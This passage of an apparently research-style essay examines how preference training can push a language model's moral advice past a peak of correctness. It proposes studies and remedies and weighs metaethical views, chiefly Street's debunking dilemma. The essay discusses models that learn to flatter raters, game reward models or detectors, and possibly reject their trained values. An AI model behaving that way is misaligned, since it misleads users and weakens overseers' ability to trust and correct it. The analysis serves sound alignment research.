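| Topic | Early slope a | Peak (nats) | Gain at 1.23 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harms | 0.8 | 7.1 | +0.70 |
| Dividing money fairly | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.15 |
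| The user's own quarrels | −0.1 | none | −0.30 |
| Average of the three | 0.33 | 1.23 | +0.19 |

A developer who watched only the average would stop at 1.23 nats. By then, advice about plain harms would have improved by only two thirds of what was possible, and advice about quarrels would already have become worse. A different mix of topics would move the peak of the average, even with the same model and raters. It therefore seems more useful to ask where correctness peaks on a given kind of question than where a model's moral disposition as a whole peaks.

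### A study that could locate a peak

Researchers could fine-tune a base model on demonstrations written by people, so that it doesn't inherit an earlier chatbot's habits. They would then fit a reward model to ordinary human comparisons and train the language model against it with no KL penalty, well beyond the point where a developer would stop. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the curve varies by chance.

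Studies would need perhaps eight or more checkpoints, most of them early, to detect a peak. In Bhatia and colleagues' runs with UltraFeedback, stances usually came close to their furthest point within the first 14 to 42% of preference training. A study that measured only at the start, middle and end could easily miss a peak.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would record proxy reward, fresh approval from human raters, moral correctness, and both total KL and the KL of the verdicts. If proxy reward rises while fresh approval falls, the cause is the reward-model gap. If approval rises while correctness falls, the cause is the rater gap. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a model from different points in training, so collecting fresh approval is practical, though they call it slow and expensive. AI judges like those in Yang, Guo and colleagues' rubric experiment are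 cheaper, but they may share the raters' tastes, so they can't be the only moral standard.

The moral cases should be new, private and absent from all the training data. The right answer should be "yes" as often as "no", and some disputes should appear twice, told once by each party.

No single standard of correctness would convince everyone, so the study should use several and report them separately:

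- cases so plain that nearly everyone agrees about them after reflection
- the rate at which the model contradicts itself when both parties to a quarrel ask the same question
- the verdicts of a panel that has plenty of time and hears both sides
- the verdicts of people trained in different moral traditions.

If the fall showed up on all four standards, it would be hard to attribute to the choice of standard. If it showed up only among, say, the Kantians, it would mostly reflect a disagreement about ethics.

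Reviewers shouldn't know which checkpoint an answer came from. They could also judge each answer twice, first quickly, as an ordinary rater would, and again after checking the facts and hearing from the other party. If answers from late in training lose more approval on the second reading than early ones do, the model has learned to exploit quick judgments. Showing other reviewers only each answer's verdict and reasons would help separate its moral quality from its charm.

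A second training run could use the slower panel's verdicts as the reward. If correctness kept rising in that run but fell in the ordinary one, training for raters' approval probably caused the fall, rather than general damage from long training. The second run would be the moral counterpart of Wen and colleagues' run with an answer key.

Testing for a fall is easier than finding the exact peak. Without needing a formula, the researchers could choose a moderate and a heavy optimization strength in advance and test whether correctness is lower at the heavy one. If correctness dropped from 78% to 75%, they would need about 3,100 independent cases at each strength for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same cases at both strengths would reduce that number, but testing each topic separately would multiply it. Bhatia and colleagues' 50 questions per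 topic were enough to track large shifts in stance but would be far too few to detect a drop this small.

### What the remedies can do for each gap

Early stopping can limit the damage from either gap if the developer can detect the gap. A second reward model can warn of the reward-model gap with little extra work. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model gave lower scores. Bai and colleagues caution that both models might make the same mistakes. This method can't detect the rater gap, because the same raters supplied both halves.

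A KL limit works much like early stopping. Aouad and colleagues' rule sets the limit near log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a response suits a given prompt. Nobody knows p precisely, and a tenfold error in p changes the limit by 2.3 nats.

The rule protects only against the reward-model gap, because the theory treats human preferences as the truth. Suppose p is 0.05 and moral correctness follows the first invented curve, which peaks at 3.6 nats. With 600 comparisons, the rule gives a budget of 3.4 nats and a moral gain of 0.60. More comparisons from the same raters make it safer to optimize for what they like, so the budget grows. With 300,000 comparisons, it is 9.6 nats, well past the moral peak, and the moral gain falls to 0.36.

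Reward ensembles have the same limitation. A developer trains several reward models and uses the lowest score they give each response, or subtracts a penalty when their scores disagree. If five reward models give a strange answer 4, 1, 0, −1 and 3 points, using the lowest score removes its advantage. But if they give a flattering answer 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2 points because the raters liked it, the lowest score is still 1.9, and the ensemble rewards the flattery too.

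Fresh comparisons also mostly help with the reward-model gap. Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons using their latest models and retrained the reward model on them. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on a mixture that included the new data. But the final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately on the newest comparisons (67%) than on the original ones (74%), probably because good answers are harder to tell apart. If raters favour flattery, retraining will mainly make the model better at flattering them.

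Better-informed raters can reduce the rater gap directly. Because an earlier project had produced summaries that raters liked but researchers thought were poor, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions and sent regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers for writing quality and accepted agreement of about 63% in return for more varied data.

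Agreement with researchers is valuable only to the extent that the researchers are right. They probably are about summaries, but training raters to agree with them on moral questions could replace the raters' bias with the developer's. Giving raters more time, the other party's account and several similar cases at once seems safer, because it informs them without telling them what to conclude. It wouldn't remove a moral error that the raters share and would still endorse after thinking it over.

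Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the raters. They subtract a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a user's false belief, just large enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than it was in the starting model. In the three-answer example at strength 6, a penalty of about 1.1 points on the flattering answer would hold it at 1%, and fair advice would reach almost 99% instead of 11%. They prove that this is the smallest change to the optimized model, measured by KL, that prevents the increase, but they haven't tested it in training. The penalty also requires a detector for users' false beliefs. On moral questions, building one means solving much of the original problem, and a strongly optimized model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

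If a developer discovers that a model has passed the peak, more training of the same kind may not undo the damage. Liu and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.1 different degrees of partisan preference and then tried to remove it. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers restored balance every time. DPO on balanced answers changed the models little, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some of the training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mixture of answers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is probably safer, so developers should keep their checkpoints until the slower moral review is finished.

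## What a peak would mean under rival accounts of moral truth

The study outlined above would report several standards of correctness separately, because people disagree about what makes a moral judgement correct. Some of that disagreement is about particular cases, and the rest is about metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral truth is and whether there is any. The vertical axis of a moral correctness curve would represent quite different things under each of the main metaethical accounts.

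### The gold measure on each account

Moral realists hold that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives the example of Hitler's depravity. Realists think his values and actions made him depraved, whatever stance anyone takes toward that fact, now or after reflection. Likewise, it could be wrong to read a flatmate's messages even if the user, the flatmate and every rater thought it was fine. On this view, the gold measure is the independent truth, the rater gap can be any size, and there could be a peak that nobody can find.

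Some realists identify moral facts with natural facts, much as water is identical with H₂O. On this view, researchers might be able to observe the gold measure, but only after deciding which natural facts are the moral ones. Street points out that these philosophers make that decision using moral judgements they already hold. Researchers would need the same judgements to decide what to measure.

On an ideal-observer view, an action is right if a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of it. Constructivists start from the values of actual people. In the version Street uses as an example, a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has this reason would survive in reflective equilibrium. She would reach that state by revising her judgements until they fitted each other and the facts. On this view, a man who thinks out-group membership is a reason to treat someone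 worse is mistaken if he would drop that judgement on reflection.

On both views, the gold measure is idealized approval, and the rater gap is the difference between that and the approval raters give within a few minutes. Researchers could estimate a peak with a well-informed panel that takes its time, though no real panel is fully informed. Street's constructivist example ties a person's reasons to her own attitudes, so two users with the same quarrel but different values might need different advice. Correctness could then peak at a different strength for each user.

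A simpler view is that an action is right if the members of some actual group approve of it. If the raters are that group, and an answer's rightness is simply their approval of it, there is no rater gap. Moral correctness would fall only if the reward model mispredicted the raters' approval, and a better reward model would fix that.

The gap reopens if the raters don't represent the group. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the backing answer, but 60% of the community would prefer the candid one. Hiring a representative sample would close this gap. Another would remain even with a perfect sample, because these views are usually about approval of actions, whereas raters approve of answers. A rater may disapprove of reading a flatmate's messages and still prefer the answer that excuses it, because it is warmer. That answer is wrong by her community's standard, and optimization can make answers like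 it more common.

If rightness depends on people's attitudes, we also need to know what happens when those attitudes change. Street discusses Peter Railton's account, on which a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If she changed so much that she would no longer want herself to want a long life, a long life would stop being part of her good. Similarly, if years of using agreeable chatbots changed what people approve of, flattery could become right, and a curve that had fallen would rise again with no change in the model. Philosophers can avoid this by "rigidifying", which means fixing the standard to the attitudes people actually have now. Researchers can do the equivalent by recording the panel's standards before training starts and continuing to use them.

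Error theorists, following J. L. Mackie, think that people who make moral judgements claim to state objective facts, and that there are no such facts. On this view there is no gold measure, so there is no rater gap and no peak. An error theorist could still plot how often users regret following a model's advice, and that curve could have a turning point, but it wouldn't measure moral correctness.

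Sterelny and Fraser list several sceptical conclusions that philosophers have drawn from evolutionary accounts of morality, including that moral judgements are false, that they are probably false and that they are unjustified. If all moral judgements are false, there is no curve of moral correctness. If they are only unjustified, the curve may exist, but nobody can know its shape.

Expressivists think moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts. Someone who says reading the messages was wrong is mainly expressing disapproval. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, whose approach is called quasi-realism, try to explain ordinary talk about moral truth and error in expressivist terms. On their view, when a rater says she may have been wrong to like an answer, she is admitting, roughly, that more information or more sympathy might change her attitude, and that she would regard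 the change as an improvement.

For an expressivist, calling a model overoptimized is itself a moral judgement, in which the speaker endorses the earlier checkpoint's advice over the later one's. The gold measure is whatever standard the person reading the curve endorses, so two expressivists with different values could look at the same data and disagree about whether there is a peak, and each could think the other wrong.

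### Street's dilemma

Street argues that evolution poses a problem for realism. Creatures that treated danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. People nearly everywhere judge that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. These are roughly the values we would expect natural selection to produce.

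Selection influenced people's considered judgements indirectly, by shaping basic tendencies such as a pull toward feeding one's offspring. Street claims that people with very different impulses would have had very different values, not that people always endorse their impulses. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, people would probably think differently about infanticide.

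A realist then has to explain how this influence relates to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, selection has been pushing people's values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. In that case, most people's moral judgements are probably mistaken.

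Suppose instead that there is a relation. Street thinks the realist must say that our ancestors did better because they could recognize moral truths. She calls this the tracking account, and thinks the adaptive link account is a simpler and better explanation. Judging that you should care for your children makes you more likely to care for them, so more of them survive. This explains why the judgement spread, whether or not it is true. The adaptive link account also explains why people tend to favour their own group. The tracking account explains this tendency poorly, since many people now think it is a mistake.

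Street concludes that we should give up realism. On her view, selection gave people their starting values, and moral truth depends on those values. A reader could also keep realism and accept the scepticism, or dispute the case against tracking. Artiga (2015) disputes it in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to a tracking relation fail.

### Approval in place of reproductive fitness

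Street says that the argument is not specific to Darwinian evolution. A similar dilemma arises for any cause of people's values that meets two conditions. The cause must have had enough influence that scepticism would follow if it distorted those values, and there must be a better explanation of its influence than that it tracked moral truth. Raters' approval is a cause of a model's moral dispositions, so the same argument may apply to it.

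A model that gets its moral dispositions from training on human approval is right only by luck if approval is unrelated to moral truth. If the two are related, the obvious explanation is that raters recognize the better answer. The competing explanation is that raters like warm, fluent and agreeable answers, and training makes a model produce more of whatever they like.

Preference training probably hasn't had enough influence for this. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was there before preference training, and Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference datasets changed models' stances fairly little. The influence would certainly be extensive if it included all the human writing a model learned from. But no rater selected that writing for approval, so the argument would then be about human culture rather than optimizing for raters.

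Whether tracking loses to a better explanation depends on the kind of question being judged. Street accepts tracking for ordinary facts, because any good explanation of why it helped our ancestors to notice predators has to mention the predators. Similarly, a rater who has checked a factual claim prefers the true answer partly because it is true. When the question is about a personal quarrel, a liking for warmth explains much of what raters choose. It explains much less when they prefer a refusal to an answer that would help someone hurt his neighbour, since the refusal isn't warmer. The natural explanation there is that raters object to violence. Street would ask why they object, which is a question about the raters' own history.

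### Why a peak is a narrower threat

An example shows how the dilemma differs from a peak. Suppose a model answers many moral questions, each with one right and one wrong option, and starts out choosing the right one 80% of the time. On every question, raters prefer one option by one point of reward. In one version they always prefer the right option, and in the other their preferences are unrelated to the truth, so they prefer the right option on half the questions.

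| Optimization strength | Right answers, if raters track the truth | Right answers, if approval is unrelated to truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |
| 2 | 97% | 66% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 51% |

If raters track the truth, correctness keeps rising. If approval is unrelated to the truth, the gains and losses cancel at first, so the curve starts out level. It then slides toward 50%, because a push in a random direction can only spoil a record that is already better than chance. Neither curve rises and then falls. (Street might not grant the realist a model that starts at 80%, since its training text comes from people whose values evolved. A model that started at 50% would simply stay there if approval were unrelated to the truth.)

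Moral correctness can rise at first only if approval tracks it early in training, so believing in a peak means rejecting the claim that approval and moral truth are unrelated. A peak is a reason to distrust the dispositions that training pushed hardest, but it is also some evidence in favour of those that light optimization produced.

### Judging the early slope

The claim that correctness rises at first is a moral claim, because it depends on judging that the answers raters prefer early on are mostly the better ones. Street describes moral reflection as using some of one's values to assess others. If most of those values are mistaken, she says, reflection is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, find the same difficulty in choosing values for AI systems. A developer who concludes that her values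 are deeply mistaken and beyond repair can't avoid the problem by building a system that follows the true moral theory, whatever it is, because choosing that target also requires a moral judgement.

Partial contamination is easier to analyse. Suppose reviewers give each answer a score K, which equals its moral correctness C plus some fraction λ of the raters' bias B toward the user's side:

K = C + λB.

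By Shapira and colleagues' covariance rule, the score that reviewers see changes at the rate

Cov(K, r) = Cov(C, r) + λ Cov(B, r),

where r is approval. Say that correctness is really falling at a rate of 0.10, and that bias toward the user is rising at 0.30. Reviewers who share half the bias will see a change of −0.10 + 0.15 = +0.05, so they will report a rise. To see any fall at all, they would have to share less than a third of the bias.

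Reviewers who share the raters' bias may report an early rise that isn't real, and they will place a real peak at too high a strength. But if they still find that moral correctness is falling, it is probably falling faster than they think. Evidence of a fall is therefore less vulnerable to the circularity objection than evidence of a rise. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are in the same direction as the raters'. Reviewers who had learned to treat all sympathy as flattery could report a fall where there was none.

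If the contamination were total, no score would mean anything, but it is hard to argue for total contamination without undermining much else. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* reports the philosopher Katia Vavova's argument that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. Street treats moral beliefs differently from other beliefs because the evolutionary explanation of our ability to spot fires and cliffs refers to real fires and cliffs, whereas the explanation of our moral judgements can leave moral facts out. Realists can question whether a belief needs an explanation that refers to the relevant facts before anyone may rely on it. Consistency tests are also less exposed to the circularity objection.

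### Moral reasons and third factors

A trait can spread by increasing reproductive fitness without anyone judging anything, but approval involves a judgment. A rater may prefer the candid answer because she thinks it is fairer to the flatmate. It is much easier to explain how a disposition could track moral truth if it was caused by a person thinking about what is fair. Street accepts that rational reflection has greatly influenced people's values, but she denies that it gives them a standpoint outside the values they started with.

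Another, more practical limit is that the reward doesn't record why a rater chose an answer. Optimization will therefore push the model to appeal to whichever motive is easier to satisfy, whether that is a concern for fairness or a liking for warmth.

Some realists reject Street's claim that tracking is the only relation they can propose. They propose a third factor that explains both why people hold certain values and why those values are correct. In David Enoch's version, survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people to value what helps them survive, and as a result many of their values are correct, even though nobody ever detected a moral truth.

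Well-being could play the same role for approval. Raters like advice that would leave a user safer, healthier and on better terms with other people, and such advice is also morally better, other things being equal. Approval and correctness would then rise together even if raters never thought about morality.

This would also explain why approval and correctness might diverge later. As in the inheritance example, raters may consider only the user's well-being, while correctness depends on everyone's. A third factor that covers only part of what matters therefore supports an early rise in correctness and predicts a later fall.

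Critics can object that this assumes well-being is good, which is a moral judgement with the same suspect history as the rest. A defender can reply that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting something they have seen. That doesn't prove that well-being is good, but the assumption seems about as safe as a moral assumption can be, and if well-being didn't matter at all, we would have bigger problems than where the peak is.

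### The raters' own history

Even a rater who thinks hard about fairness has a sense of fairness shaped by evolution, upbringing and culture. If Street's dilemma defeats moral realism for human beings generally, it does so for the raters as well.

But the argument casts the same doubt on the expert panel, anyone who writes an answer key and everyone whose writing went into the training data, so it is no longer specifically about preference training. Someone who accepts this scepticism can't say that training has pushed a model past its moral peak, because she has no grounds for thinking that its moral correctness ever rose.

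Dale and Saad distinguish global debunking arguments, which target all of a person's moral values, from local ones, which target particular values. They consider global arguments arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up most of what one believes. Philosophers have used local arguments against retribution, egoism and the idea that humans matter more than other animals.

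Local arguments are more useful for predicting the shape of a curve. Dale and Saad consider the possibility that people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible among our ancestors, not because digital minds matter less. Nearly all raters might then share the bias, and their approval would mislead a model about digital minds from the first training step, as in the earlier example of obedience to parents.

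The history of people's values still matters under constructivism. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would drop this belief if fully informed, because of certain facts about evolution. On a constructivist view, evidence for those facts is evidence that the belief is mistaken. The same holds for a rater who would take back her approval if she learned that she had liked an answer only for its flattery. Showing raters what has been swaying them could therefore be a good way to estimate their idealized approval.

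They also argue that constructivism may itself be open to debunking, because its defenders present it as true regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street answers this objection in a note, saying that an alien with completely different values could reach the same view from the same considerations, so the view doesn't depend on the particular values that evolution gave humans. This is a reasonable partial reply, but she admits that a full one would also have to deal with reasons for belief, which she thinks are open to a similar dilemma.

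Dale and Saad distinguish the correct goal for a system from the goal its designers intend and the goal they actually specify. In these terms, the rater gap lies mostly between the correct and intended goals, and the reward-model gap mostly between the intended and specified goals. Debunking arguments can widen the first gap if designers draw the wrong conclusion from them, and the second if designers draw the right conclusion but fail to convey it to the system.

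Dale and Saad doubt that ordinary RLHF would teach a model to handle such arguments well. Most adults have had a lifetime of feedback on their behaviour, yet it would be foolish to rest a high-stakes decision on how an untrained adult would respond to such an argument. Dale and Saad think it would probably be better to use human feedback to train a system to ask an overseer before it takes any high-stakes action. They also think it safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because people may still be able to correct a system that has changed too little. This is another reason to stop short of an estimated peak.

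A capable model might apply these arguments to itself. Dale and Saad warn that a system trained to respond to debunking arguments could come to question values it got from evolved and imperfectly rational humans. A model whose moral correctness had peaked and then fallen would have a reason to distrust the effects of heavy optimization, but not to reject everything people taught it.

### If there is no single set of human values

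Under most of these accounts, there is something to compare a proxy with. Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, questions whether this is true for human values. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Steiner thinks that different explanations of what a person wants can fit her behavior equally well, but he also denies that there is a hidden fact for researchers to uncover.

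In the final post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner contrasts "Absolute Goodhart", in which optimization drives a proxy away from a person's true values, with "Relative Goodhart", in which it drives different reasonable ways of inferring her values away from each other. The two agree in simple cases. If a trainer rewards dolphins for each piece of litter they bring, and the dolphins start tearing the litter up, everyone agrees that this isn't what the trainer wanted. They differ in strange situations, where Steiner thinks the idea of human preferences breaks down. He denies that there is some indescribably good world we could reach by finding the right values.

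If he is right, human values have no single gold curve, but researchers could still draw several. Here are invented gains, in percentage points, for one model on three reasonable readings of what people want from moral advice.

| Optimization | What raters endorse after a day's thought | What raters endorse after hearing both parties | What users endorse a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | +9 | +8 | +9 |
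| Moderate | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Heavy | +15 | −6 | +3 |

Up to moderate optimization, all three readings show that the model has improved. Under heavy optimization, one shows a further gain while the other two show a loss, and on Steiner's view there may be no further fact about which is correct. In that case there is no single peak, only a range of optimization strengths over which the readings conflict. A developer can still choose where to stop, for example at the strength where the lowest of the three readings is highest, which here is moderate optimization. If all three fell, the lack of a single true reading would hardly matter.

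The choice of readings still matters, and Steiner thinks it should depend on how people want to be understood. He accepts that this is circular, because people's views about how others should interpret them are also preferences that someone has to infer in the same way. The circularity seems tolerable in the flatmate case, where most users would probably say they want to be judged by what they think after calming down. It's harder to accept if people disagree about which of their own states of mind should count.

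Steiner's argument bears most directly on constructivist views, because there are many ways to idealize a person's approval and no obvious way to pick one. It threatens realism less, because a realist doesn't think moral truth consists in human preferences. She can agree that those preferences have no single correct description and still think that reading the messages was wrong. The argument also doesn't affect the reward-model gap in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the gold reward there is a definite number.

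He thinks costly human checks on an AI system's behaviour can work, if slowly, as long as people understand what the system is doing, but fail dramatically once people don't. That would also produce a rise and then a fall, with the turning point set by the limits of the raters' understanding. One commenter on the post objected that staying in familiar territory isn't always possible, because the future will differ from the past whatever anyone chooses. On a question as new as what people owe to digital minds, reasonable interpretations of human values may conflict before any optimization, in which case there is no early rise common to them all.
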